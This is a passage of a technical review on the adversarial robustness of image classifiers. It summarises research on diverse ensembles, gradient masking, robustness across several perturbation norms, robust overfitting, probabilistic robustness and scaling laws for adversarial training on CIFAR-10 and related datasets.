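| Ordinary | 3 | 93.9% | 0% | 1.1% | 0% |
| ADP | 3 | 92.8% | 0% | 9.3% | 0% |
| ADP | 8 | 93.4% | 0% | 12.7% | 2.5% |
| GAL | 3 | 88.3% | 39.8% | 9.3% | 0% |
| GAL | 8 | 92.4% | 21.7% | 38.8% | 0.9% |
| DVERGE | 3 | 91.3% | 51.0% | 37.4% | 2.2% |
| DVERGE | 8 | 91.1% | 65.0% | 56.5% | 10.7% |

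The eight-member ADP ensemble was more accurate under white-box attacks than under transfer attacks, which Yang and colleagues recognise as a sign of obfuscated gradients. DVERGE shows no such sign. Its resistance to transfer attacks is substantial but depends on what the attacker knows. When the attacker used separately trained DVERGE ensembles to generate the attacks, accuracy at ε = 0.03 fell from 51.0% to 23.8% with three members and from 65.0% to 32.0% with eight. DVERGE offers little protection at this ε against an attacker who has the weights.

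### Smoothness as well as diversity

*TRS* (transferability-reduced smooth training, 2021) explains why perpendicular gradients are not enough. Two networks can have decision boundaries that run close together even if their gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere. The gradient at an image describes the loss only near that image, and in a network with sharp curvature, the gradient changes over a short distance.

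The paper bounds the probability that a targeted attack on network F also works on network G:

P(transfer) ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G) / ( ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε² )

Here ξ_F and ξ_G are the average losses of networks F and G on clean images, and ℓ_min is the lowest loss either network has for the target class on any clean image. S is the largest cosine between the two networks' gradients, B limits the gradients' length, and β limits how quickly the gradients change with the image. The bound applies only when the denominator is positive.

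If both average losses are 0.2, ℓ_min is 5, εB is 1 and βε² is 0.5, the bound is 16% when the gradients point in the same direction and 14% when they are perpendicular. If the networks are less smooth, with βε² = 2, the bound for perpendicular gradients is 31%. In this example, smoothness affects the bound much more than the angle does. For real networks the formula is only a guide, because one clean image that either network confidently assigns to the target class makes ℓ_min almost zero.

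For each pair of members, TRS adds two penalties to the average cross-entropy:

λₐ · |cos(g_F, g_G)| + λ_b · max over ‖x̂ − x‖∞ ≤ δ of ( ‖∇L_F(x̂)‖₂ + ‖∇L_G(x̂)‖₂ )

The absolute value in the first term favours perpendicular gradients over opposite ones. For the second term, an inner attack uses PGD to find the nearby point where the gradients are largest, and training then shrinks the gradients there. The next table compares the full method with two reduced versions and with the earlier ensembles on CIFAR-10.

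| Training | FGSM, ε = 0.02 | PGD, 50 steps, ε = 0.01 | PGD, 50 steps, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 58.8% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| GAL | 19.2% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| Cosine penalty only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cosine penalty, gradients shrunk at the image only | 35.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| TRS | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

With the cosine penalty alone, the ensemble had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, which takes one gradient step, but 0% under PGD, which takes many, even with half the budget. Single-step adversarial training has the same weakness. Shrinking the gradients at the image helped somewhat, and finding and shrinking the largest gradients in its neighbourhood helped much more.

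The TRS results look less like gradient masking than ADP's. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, accuracy was only slightly lower under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy (91.7%) than under ordinary PGD (93.0%). Under transfer attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.06, TRS kept more than 25% accuracy while the competing ensembles fell below 6%. But the PGD tests on CIFAR-10 stopped at ε = 0.02, about 5/255, where accuracy had already fallen to 15.1%.

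### Ensembles made from one network

Training several networks takes a lot of computation, so some designers build an ensemble from a single network. *Improving Adversarial Robustness for Free with Snapshot Ensemble* (Wang, 2021) saves the weights from the last few updates of ordinary training and averages the predictions of these snapshots. The abstract claims 5% to 30% more accuracy than adversarial training, but the experiments compare the method with ordinary training. By default, the multi-step attack takes two steps of 0.02 with no random start. At ε = 0.01, each step is as wide as the whole box of allowed perturbations, so the attack can only jump from edge to edge. Snapshots a few updates apart are also nearly identical, so an attack on one should transfer easily to the rest.

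Another approach gives each model in the ensemble a differently transformed copy of the image. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) designed adaptive attacks against such ensembles and concluded that the ensembles are less robust than expected.

The best-known recent design, *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), combines predictions across image resolutions and across the layers of one network. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-evaluated it and found gradient masking, and concluded that the original tests had overstated its robustness. The defence has three parts. It first makes several noisy copies of the image, each at its own resolution dᵢ:

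xᵢ = Upscale( Downscale(x, dᵢ) + noise ) + more noise

The network receives all the copies stacked together. Classifiers attached to several intermediate layers each make a prediction, and a function called CrossMax combines these predictions in a way meant to be more robust than taking their mean.

Low resolution restricts the attacker. Suppose the defence averages each 8-by-8 block of a 32-by-32 image into one pixel, leaving a 4-by-4 image. A perturbation of 8/255 with random signs mostly cancels out, typically changing each average by only 1/255. But a perturbation with the same sign throughout a block keeps its full strength, so an attacker can still use broad patches, similar to those the translation-invariant attack of 2019 produced.

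Two features of this design can mislead a gradient attack. The noise makes the gradients stochastic, and a robust way of combining predictions, such as the median, can hide most of the layers from the attack. If five layers score a class 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median is 3, and a small change to any of the other four scores does not change it. The gradient therefore reaches only one layer, though an attacker has to change three scores to move the median far.

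Both problems had known solutions by 2018. Expectation over transformation deals with the noise, and BPDA can replace the combining function with a plain mean when the attack computes the gradient.

### Members that are robust themselves

Yang and colleagues also tested ensembles trained with PGD adversarial training at ε = 8/255, with and without DVERGE. They used the same attacks as in their earlier comparison.

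| Training | Members | Clean | Transfer, ε = 0.03 | White-box, ε = 0.01 | White-box, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 3 | 77.2% | 73.2% | 69.1% | 48.2% |
| Adversarial | 8 | 79.4% | 74.9% | 70.9% | 48.9% |
| Adversarial and DVERGE | 3 | 81.4% | 75.3% | 71.4% | 44.1% |
| Adversarial and DVERGE | 8 | 85.0% | 76.8% | 72.3% | 40.8% |

With three members, adversarial training without any diversity objective was 22 points more accurate than DVERGE under transfer attacks and 46 points more accurate under white-box attacks at ε = 0.03, but it lost 14 points of clean accuracy. DVERGE was only slightly faster to train, taking 10.5 hours for three members compared with 11.5 hours for adversarial training.

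Adding DVERGE to adversarial training raised clean accuracy by 4 to 6 points and transfer accuracy by about 2, but lowered white-box accuracy at ε = 0.03 by 4 points with three members and 8 with eight. Yang and colleagues attribute this loss to limited capacity, because weights used for diverse but fragile features are not available for robust ones. The comparison is not quite clean, because adversarial training alone attacked the whole ensemble, while the combined version attacked each member separately.

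The evidence for other combinations is weaker. Pang and colleagues reported that ADP raised the accuracy of a PGD-trained ensemble at ε = 0.02 from 32.8% to 36.2%, but they used the same weak ten-step attack as before. Kariyappa and Qureshi combined GAL with adversarial examples from a frozen network. For five ResNet-20s at ε = 0.03, accuracy under the worst transfer attack was 50.0% with GAL alone, 65.9% with the frozen network's examples alone, and 71.3% with both. As in DVERGE's results, a diversity objective added a few points against transfer attacks when the members already trained on adversarial examples.

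*Learning from Peers* (2025), which proposes a collaborative form of ensemble training, describes two newer methods. One makes the members' internal representations less alike, and the other draws on earlier stages of training. According to *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), some recent work saves time by generating the training examples with faster but weaker attacks. This makes a strong final test more important. *CARE* (2024), which reviews ensembles for security applications, cites several studies in which attackers easily evaded ensembles and considers it unclear whether they improve robustness at all.

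None of these experiments shows that a diverse ensemble beats one adversarially trained network of the same total size. Yang and colleagues did not train such a network, and going from three adversarially trained members to eight raised their ensemble's accuracy by only 0.7 points under white-box attack at ε = 0.03. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, a single ResNet-18 with PGD training and weight averaging had 50.49% accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, with a slightly larger perturbation budget. A ResNet-18 has several times as many weights as eight ResNet-20s together, so the comparison is inconclusive, but it gives no reason to prefer an ensemble when the attacker has the weights.

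## Robustness outside the attacks used in training, 2018–2026

Most of the robust accuracies in the earlier sections come from tests with the same norm and budget as the training attack. A network that does well in such a test can still fail when an attacker changes the image in another way or by a larger amount. It is also less robust on new images than on its training images, and this gap can widen as training continues. These failures can occur without gradient masking, because the min-max objective covers only one kind of perturbation, up to one size, on the training images. Even a perfect inner attack would not guarantee robustness to other perturbations or on other images.

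### Other kinds of perturbation

Maini and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks with an L-infinity budget of 0.03 (just under 8/255), an L2 budget of 0.5 and an L1 budget of 12. None of the regions these budgets define contains another. The L-infinity attacker can change all 3,072 colour values by 0.03 each, while the L1 attacker can change twelve of them across their whole range. A network trained on L-infinity PGD had 50.7% accuracy under L-infinity attacks and 57.3% under L2 attacks, but only 16.0% under L1 attacks. PGD with L1 steps alone lowered accuracy to 16.5%, so an attacker could find these adversarial examples by following the network's gradients.

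On MNIST, gradient masking hides part of the same weakness. With an L2 budget of 2, a network trained against L-infinity attacks at ε = 0.3 had 68.8% accuracy under PGD but 18.2% under the boundary attack, which uses only the predicted labels. With an L1 budget of 10, its accuracy was 61.8% under PGD and 5.3% under the pointwise attack, which also uses no gradients. Maini and colleagues connect this to the brightness thresholds in the first layer of such networks. An L-infinity budget of 0.3 can't turn a black pixel white, but an L2 budget of 2 can flip four pixels completely, and an L1 budget of 10 can flip ten. Gradients give an attack little guidance towards such flips, because a small change to a pixel below the threshold has no effect.

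Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, had already concluded that MNIST was "far from being solved". They proposed a classifier that learns a separate generative model of each digit and compares how well each model accounts for the image. Most of the adversarial examples they found for it lay near the point where a person would also hesitate between two digits. However, the classifier was not robust under every norm. According to figures that Maini and colleagues collected, it had 80% accuracy under L2 attacks with a budget of 1.5 but 8% under L-infinity attacks with a budget of 0.3. A version that first converts the image to pure black and white had 77% accuracy under the L-infinity attacks but 39% under the L2 attacks.

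Rotations and shifts fall outside all three budgets, since even a one-pixel shift can change many pixel values by far more than 8/255. Tramèr and Boneh therefore included both among their training attacks for CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019).

### Why two norms can conflict

Robustness to one norm can rule out robustness to another. Suppose each input in the positive class has a first value of +1 and 1,000 other values of +0.02, and each input in the negative class has the same values with minus signs. A classifier that uses only the first value resists every L-infinity perturbation of size 0.04, while one that adds up the other 1,000 values resists every L1 perturbation of size 2, because such a perturbation changes their sum, which is 20 or −20, by at most 2.

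On some data, no classifier can resist both L1 and L-infinity attacks. For example, an L1 attacker can change the first value of a positive input from +1 to −1, and an L-infinity attacker can raise the small values of a negative input from −0.02 to +0.02. The two attacked inputs are then identical, so any classifier mislabels at least one of them.

Tramèr and Boneh found a conflict of this kind on MNIST, where L-infinity training interfered with robustness to L1 and L2 attacks. Networks trained only on the norm they were tested against had 91.1% accuracy under L-infinity attacks, 71.8% under L2 and 78.5% under L1. One network trained on all three norms had 76.7%, 58.3% and 53.9%, respectively. The drop in accuracy was smaller on CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and an L1 budget of 7.84. A network trained on both norms had 65.7% accuracy under L-infinity attacks and 62.5% under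 L1, compared with 71.0% and 66.2% for networks trained on only one. These figures, which Maini and colleagues reproduce, are probably too high, because the tests apparently ran each attack only once. In Maini and colleagues' own tests, using up to ten random restarts lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points.

### Training on several norms at once

The natural extension of the min-max objective lets the attacker choose a norm for each image and then use that norm's budget. The set of allowed perturbations is the union of the three regions. Tramèr and Boneh approximated the maximum over this union in two ways:

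- The worst-of method runs a separate PGD attack for each norm and trains on the perturbation with the highest loss.
- The average method runs the same attacks and trains on all the resulting perturbations.

Each of these attacks searches only its own region. Maini and colleagues' alternative, multi steepest descent (MSD), chooses between the norms again at every step:

```
δ ← 0
repeat T times:
    g ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to δ
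    for each norm p in {∞, 2, 1}:
        δ_p ← project δ + v_p onto the budget for norm p
    δ ← whichever δ_p gives the highest loss
```

Here v_p is the best step for norm p. For L-infinity and L2, it is the usual PGD step. The exact L1 step changes only the value with the largest gradient, which makes progress slow. MSD picks a random number k between 5 and 20 and changes the k values with the largest gradients by α/k each. To project onto the L1 budget, it subtracts the same amount from the size of every change and sets any negative result to zero. With a budget of 6, for example, changes of 5, 3 and 1 become 4, 2 and 0.

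MSD needs one gradient per step, plus a loss calculation for each norm. On CIFAR-10 it took 50 steps, while the separate attacks of the other two methods took 140 steps in total. The table gives Maini and colleagues' results on the first 1,000 test images. An image counts towards the last column only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack in all three norms.

| CIFAR-10 training | Clean | L-infinity, 0.03 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 | Union |
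|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity PGD | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| L2 PGD | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| L1 PGD | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Worst-of | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Average | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Compared with L-infinity training, MSD was 2.7 points less accurate under L-infinity attacks and 2.2 points less accurate on clean images, but 37 points more accurate under L1 attacks. The L1-trained network showed gradient masking. Its accuracy was 69.1% under L1 PGD, the attack used in training, but 8.4% under the pointwise attack.

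MSD was also easier to tune. On MNIST, only 10% of the settings tried for the worst-of method gave more than 40% accuracy on the union, while about 40% of the MSD runs exceeded 50%. The best MNIST networks reached 58.4% with MSD, 42.1% with worst-of and 34.9% with the average method. For CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues had to lower the L2 training budget from 0.5 to 0.3 to get good results from the worst-of and average methods.

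MSD's lead depends on the comparison. With the smaller CIFAR-10 budgets that Tramèr and Boneh used, MSD had 63.2% accuracy on the union of L-infinity and L1 attacks, only 2.1 points more than their worst-of network. Most of the benefit on CIFAR-10 comes from including the other norms in training, and a smaller part from how the attack combines them. MSD also covers only the norms it trains on, so nothing in its objective protects against rotations.

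### Larger budgets

True robust accuracy cannot rise as ε grows, because a larger box contains every smaller one. At ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier then gives every image the same label, so on ten equally common classes it cannot exceed 10% robust accuracy.

Accuracy starts to drop at perturbations well below the size used in training. The next table shows points on the accuracy curve for an ensemble of three CIFAR-10 networks that Yang and colleagues trained with PGD at ε = 8/255 (0.031). The last point is the limit that applies to every classifier.

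| Test budget ε | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.2% | 69.1% | 48.2% | at most 10% |

Between 0.01 and 0.03, the ensemble's accuracy falls by about one percentage point for every 0.001 increase in the perturbation budget. At that rate, it would reach 10% at about 0.067, roughly twice the training budget. The decline may not be linear, however, and on MNIST accuracy drops sharply just beyond ε = 0.3. In both cases the training loss has no term for perturbations larger than ε, so training does not directly push decision boundaries any further away than that.

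Training at a larger ε protects against larger perturbations, but attacks that exceed the new budget can still succeed, and robust overfitting, the loss of robust accuracy on test images late in training, gets worse. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, trained CIFAR-10 networks at budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255 and found that this loss grew with the budget.

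### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, accuracy on test images usually keeps improving or holds steady long after the network has learned its training images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that in adversarial training, test accuracy under attack can decline instead. They trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD for 200 epochs and divided the learning rate by ten after epochs 100 and 150. Accuracy under PGD on test images jumped to 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then declined to 48.6% by the end of training, although the loss on attacked training images continued to fall.

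Clean accuracy rose by half a point between those two checkpoints, and accuracy on attacked training images keeps improving, so neither measure reveals robust overfitting. Robust overfitting appears under the same attack that training uses, but only on images the network has not seen, whereas a stronger attack on the training images would reveal catastrophic overfitting.

Rice and colleagues found the same decline on every dataset they tried. The table gives accuracy under PGD at the best checkpoint and at the end of training.

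| Dataset and budget | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, L-infinity 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The ImageNet result is the least certain. Rice and colleagues continued training a network that others had released, and its accuracy varied so much that the final figure has a standard deviation of almost nine points. Its clean accuracy also fell, by 13.5 points.

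The sudden improvement after the learning-rate cut suggested that the schedule might be causing the later fall in robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues tried four smoother schedules, including a linear and a cosine decline. These made the accuracy curves smoother, but robust accuracy still peaked and then fell, and each peak was lower than with the original schedule. Widening the network raised both the best and the final robust accuracy but did not close the gap between them.

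### Early stopping and the claims of newer methods

The simplest remedy is to keep the best checkpoint. Choosing it on the test set would be a form of cheating, so Rice and colleagues chose it using 1,000 held-out training images. With a ResNet-18, the chosen checkpoint had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on that set.

Early stopping also changed the ranking of methods. The reported accuracy of TRADES on CIFAR-10 was 56.6% under 20-step PGD, but its released code stops training one epoch after the first learning-rate cut, when robustness peaks. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its accuracy fell to 49.4%. PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% on the same architecture and under the same attack. They concluded that early stopping could match the gains from almost all recent improvements to PGD training.

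That conclusion rests on tests with PGD. In Uesato and colleagues' comparison on equal training schedules, the two methods performed almost equally under a 20-step attack, but TRADES did much better under the stronger MultiTargeted attack. TRADES may therefore have an advantage that PGD tests do not detect.

Rice and colleagues then tried the usual remedies for overfitting on a ResNet-18. These included cutout, which hides a random square of each training image, and mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels.

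| Remedy | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| L1 penalty on the weights | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| L2 penalty on the weights | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% |

Each of these remedies was either too weak to prevent the decline or so strong that it held back learning. Only additional unlabelled images, combined with early stopping, clearly improved on early stopping alone.

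### Explanations for robust overfitting

Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) proved in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* that there are large networks with arbitrarily low error on attacked training data that still generalise well under attack. The proof assumes clean, well-separated classes and a suitable perturbation size. It constructs the networks directly, so it does not show that training would find them. Shi and colleagues also conclude that some gap between robust accuracy on training and test data is inevitable.

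Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, looked at the activation function. For a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = w₂ᵀσ(W₁x), the second derivatives with respect to the image are

∇²f(x) = W₁ᵀ diag( σ″(W₁x) ⊙ w₂ ) W₁

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A more sharply curved activation σ therefore tends to give a more sharply curved output, and for a given score and gradient, a smaller perturbation is then enough to change the label. SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, has a second derivative of at most 0.5. For LiSHT, the most curved activation they tested, the maximum is 2.

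After 10-step PGD training on CIFAR-10, the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images was 45.1 points with LiSHT, 33.2 with ReLU and 7.2 with SiLU. The gap was smaller with SiLU than with ReLU because training accuracy under attack was lower, at 56.2% instead of 82.5%. Final test accuracy under attack was about the same, at 49.3% with ReLU and 48.9% with SiLU, and ReLU with early stopping did best at 51.1%. On CIFAR-100, SiLU ended at 24.3% and ReLU at 18.8%, but early stopping brought both to about 26%. A low-curvature activation such as SiLU can make early stopping less necessary, but these results give no evidence that it adds robustness beyond what early stopping provides.

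Wei and colleagues argue that a network becomes easier to attack on new images later in training because it discards features that are useful for more than one class. Wheels, for example, are useful for both cars and lorries. They help the network rule out the other eight CIFAR-10 classes, but they also raise the score of the wrong vehicle. Suppose a network gives a car scores of 3 for car, 2 for lorry and 0 for bird, with the lorry score coming from the wheels. The loss is 0.35. If the network relied on a car-only feature and the scores became 3, 0 and 0, the loss would fall to 0.09. In their account, the network uses both types of feature while the loss is high, then drops the shared ones to lower the loss further.

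To measure the use of shared features, they multiply each output of the network's second-last layer by its weight for class i. Averaged over attacked test images of that class, these products form a vector Aᵢ. The measure adds up the positive similarities between classes:

CAS = Σ over i ≠ j of max( cos(Aᵢ, Aⱼ), 0 )

On CIFAR-10, this sum grew until the most robust checkpoint, at epoch 108 of 200, and had dropped substantially by the end of training. The drop was larger for networks trained at a larger ε, which also overfit more. This evidence is correlational, and the sum would also drop if memorising individual training images reduced robustness and the loss of shared features were a side effect. Wei and colleagues accept that memorisation plays a part.

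### Softer labels and flatter weights

If the shared-feature account is right, it should help to give the network labels that allow some probability for the lorry when the image is a car. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, used such labels in a method called knowledge distillation. A teacher network's predictions supply part of the training target:

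(1 − λ) · L(θ, x + δ, y) + λ · KL( student's prediction ‖ teacher's prediction )

Wei and colleagues cite a result in which this approach raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48%. In their own test with distillation, the sum of similarities was nearly the same at the best and last checkpoints. That fits their account, although a softer target also makes the network less likely to memorise each image.

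Singla and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues also used weight averaging. In Pan and Yao's later benchmark, adding averaging to PGD training raised accuracy under AutoAttack by about six points. The benchmark uses the best checkpoint from each run, so averaging seems to do more than prevent robustness from declining late in training.

Adversarial weight perturbation adds a second inner attack, on the network's weights. Before each update, it shifts the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss on the attacked images. It computes the update at the shifted weights and then removes the shift. Training therefore favours weights for which nearby weights also give a low loss. Singla and colleagues note that the method can lengthen training.

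### Probabilistic robustness

Adversarial training prepares a network for the worst perturbation within the budget, but many disturbances, such as sensor noise, are random rather than chosen by an attacker. Probabilistic robustness, the probability that the network classifies an image correctly after a random perturbation, is a more relevant measure for these. A network can have high probabilistic robustness and still be easy to attack. Suppose a flat decision boundary lies at an L2 distance of 0.3 from a CIFAR-10 image. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per colour value has a typical length of 5.5, but it crosses the boundary only about 0.13% of the time, because almost all of the noise runs parallel to the boundary. An attacker who moves the image directly towards the boundary can cross it every time with a perturbation about one eighteenth as long.

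Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, propose a method that aims at this measure. They derive a lower bound on probabilistic robustness that looks complicated but reduces to

probabilistic robustness ≥ 1 − (average loss under random noise) / (lowest loss at which an error can occur)

When a classifier mislabels an image, some wrong class is at least as probable as the correct one. The correct class then has a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy is at least 0.69. If the average loss under noise is 0.07, the classifier can mislabel at most about 10% of the noisy copies.

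The most direct way to improve this bound is to train on random noise, which other researchers have found gives almost no protection against attacks. Zhang and colleagues instead train on samples that are both close to the image and likely to fool the network. To produce each sample, they start from a random image and take 100 noisy gradient steps that lower

0.3 · ‖x′ − x‖₂² − 0.42 · L(θ, x′, y)

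Weighting the samples by exp(−0.42 · L) would in theory make training equivalent to training on plain noise. It would also leave almost no weight on the difficult images, so the samples are weighted by exp(−0.001 · L) instead.

The table compares the method with three others, all using a ResNet-18. The noise columns show probabilistic robustness at the largest noise scale, 0.2, and the PGD columns show accuracy against a 20-step attack at ε = 8/255.

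| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, noise | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, noise | CIFAR-100, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.00% | 77.03% | 45.80% | 46.90% | 22.48% |
| TRADES | 79.62% | 77.33% | 48.78% | 56.24% | 26.74% |
| MART | 78.56% | 78.29% | 51.30% | 51.76% | 26.88% |
| Probabilistic | 82.44% | 80.62% | 32.53% | 59.78% | 17.50% |

The probabilistic method scores 95.53% on CIFAR-10 at a noise scale of 0.1, well above its clean accuracy, so the noise columns presumably cover only images that the network classifies correctly without noise.

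On CIFAR-10, the method was 3.6 points more accurate than PGD training under noise but 13.3 points less accurate under attack. Zhang and colleagues call this drop a "nominal decrease" and attribute it to their weighting, which they say keeps the network from concentrating on extreme cases. But in their own control without the weighting, accuracy under PGD attack was just as low (32.15%). The weights can hardly have had an effect, because an image with a loss of 10 still receives 99% of the weight of an image with no loss. The drop more likely comes from the training samples, because the method keeps them near the original image with a squared L2 penalty instead of an L-infinity budget. Zhang and colleagues did not test with AutoAttack, which could lower the accuracy under attack further.

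The case for average-case training is stronger on CIFAR-100, where it raised accuracy under noise by 12.9 points and lowered accuracy under PGD by 5.0. But TRADES achieved almost three quarters of the gain under noise and also raised accuracy under PGD by 4.3 points, and its standard recipe uses a tenth as many attack steps.

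## More data, larger models and the cost in accuracy, 2019–2026

Additional images reduce robust overfitting, which suggests that adversarially trained networks have too few images to learn from. Between 2020 and 2025, the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack rose from about 57% without additional images to about 75% with them. Most of the gain came from more training images and larger networks, with much the same inner attack as in 2017.

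### Why robustness takes more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that a robust classifier can need far more training examples than an accurate one. Their proof uses data drawn from two Gaussian clouds, a model that Uesato and colleagues later used to study unlabelled data.

An example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose each input has 3,072 values. Each value has mean +1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, with noise of standard deviation 5. A simple classifier flips the signs of its negative training examples, then averages all n examples to get its weights w. Each weight is then 1 plus an error with standard deviation 5/√n.

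With a single training example, the errors in the weights are large, but they mostly cancel on a clean input, and the classifier is right about 98.5% of the time. An attacker who can change each input value by 0.5 can reduce the margin by 0.5‖w‖₁, as in logistic regression. The L1 norm ignores signs, so the errors add up instead of canceling. They raise the average absolute weight from 1 to about 4.1, and robust accuracy is about 1%. With 25 examples, the average absolute weight falls to 1.17 and robust accuracy rises to about 99.9%.

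This result explains how a classifier can have enough data to be accurate but far too little to be robust. It does not give the number of images that a network needs, because photographs do not follow a Gaussian distribution.

### From web images to generated ones

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, took 500,000 images from a large web collection, labelled them with an ordinary classifier and added them to CIFAR-10. Their network had 59.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 53.1% for the original TRADES network.

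Researchers then replaced web images with the output of diffusion models, networks that learn to turn random noise into a picture step by step. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) used 100 million such images, and *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used 50 million from a better generator. The table shows results for one architecture, a 70-layer wide ResNet with 267 million weights. The first two rows come from the leaderboard that Gowal and colleagues reproduced, and the last two from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025).

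| Additional CIFAR-10 images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| From the web | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Generated, 2021 | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| Generated, 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The training recipes also differed, so the table does not isolate the effect of data. Wu and colleagues came closer to isolating it by changing only the mixture of training images for one vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. Trained on CIFAR-10 alone, it had 56.9% accuracy under 40-step PGD and 77.2% on clean images. Trained on generated images alone, it had 73.6% and 94.4%. The best mixture contained 90% generated images and had only 0.2 points more robust accuracy than generated images alone.

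It is surprising that a generator trained on CIFAR-10 can help this much, since it adds no new photographs. But with generated images, the network seldom sees the same picture twice, so it has less opportunity to memorise its training set.

Both the quality and the number of generated images matter. In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) ranked six million generated images by how easily a robust classifier could tell them from real ones. They split the ranking into ten equal groups and trained a ResNet-18 on each group together with CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy differed by up to four points between groups and was highest with the most realistic images.

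### Scaling laws

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used more than 230 training runs to measure how robustness depends on the number of weights, the number of training images and image quality. They trained eight wide ResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images, using TRADES with a ten-step attack. They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a network's internal features on generated and real images. Lower values are better, and their generators had FIDs from 35.54 to 1.65.

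Their main formula for the loss on test images has three terms:

L = A/N^α + B(1 + FID)^v / D^γ + E(1 + FID)^u

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the number of images grows. The third does not depend on either, so it sets a floor. The fitted floor is 0.56 at an FID of 1.76 and 0.48 for perfect images.

The formula also indicates how to divide a fixed amount of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues found that training takes about C = 7,822 · N · D arithmetic operations, compared with 6 · N · D for a language model. One reason is the inner attack. Each update costs as much as 27 forward passes through the network, nine times the cost of an ordinary update. Another is that a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image, about 145 on average if this formula is right. Minimising the loss for fixed C gives

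N ∝ C^(γ/(α+γ)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+γ))

The fitted exponents are 0.48 for network size and 0.52 for the number of training images, so with 100 times the computation, the best network is about 9 times as large and trains on about 11 times as many images. When the generated images were poor, a fit to the training curves gave 0.73 and 0.27, which favours a larger network because adding more poor images helps little.

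By this measure, the 2023 network of Wang, Pang and colleagues was too large for the computation used to train it. A network with 79 million weights, less than a third as many, reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack with the same training computation. The largest network in the study trained on 500 million images, 300 million of them distinct, and took more than 10²¹ operations. It reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images.

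### The predicted ceiling

The formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with perfect images and unlimited computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors.

The largest runs behind the fit used roughly 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, so the estimate extrapolates the fit by nearly ten orders of magnitude. The ceiling also depends on the choice of formula. For images with an FID of 1.76, a simpler fit in the same paper, without a floor, predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, which is below the main formula's minimum of 0.56. The experiments are good evidence that progress through scale alone is slow, but much weaker evidence for a limit at 90%.

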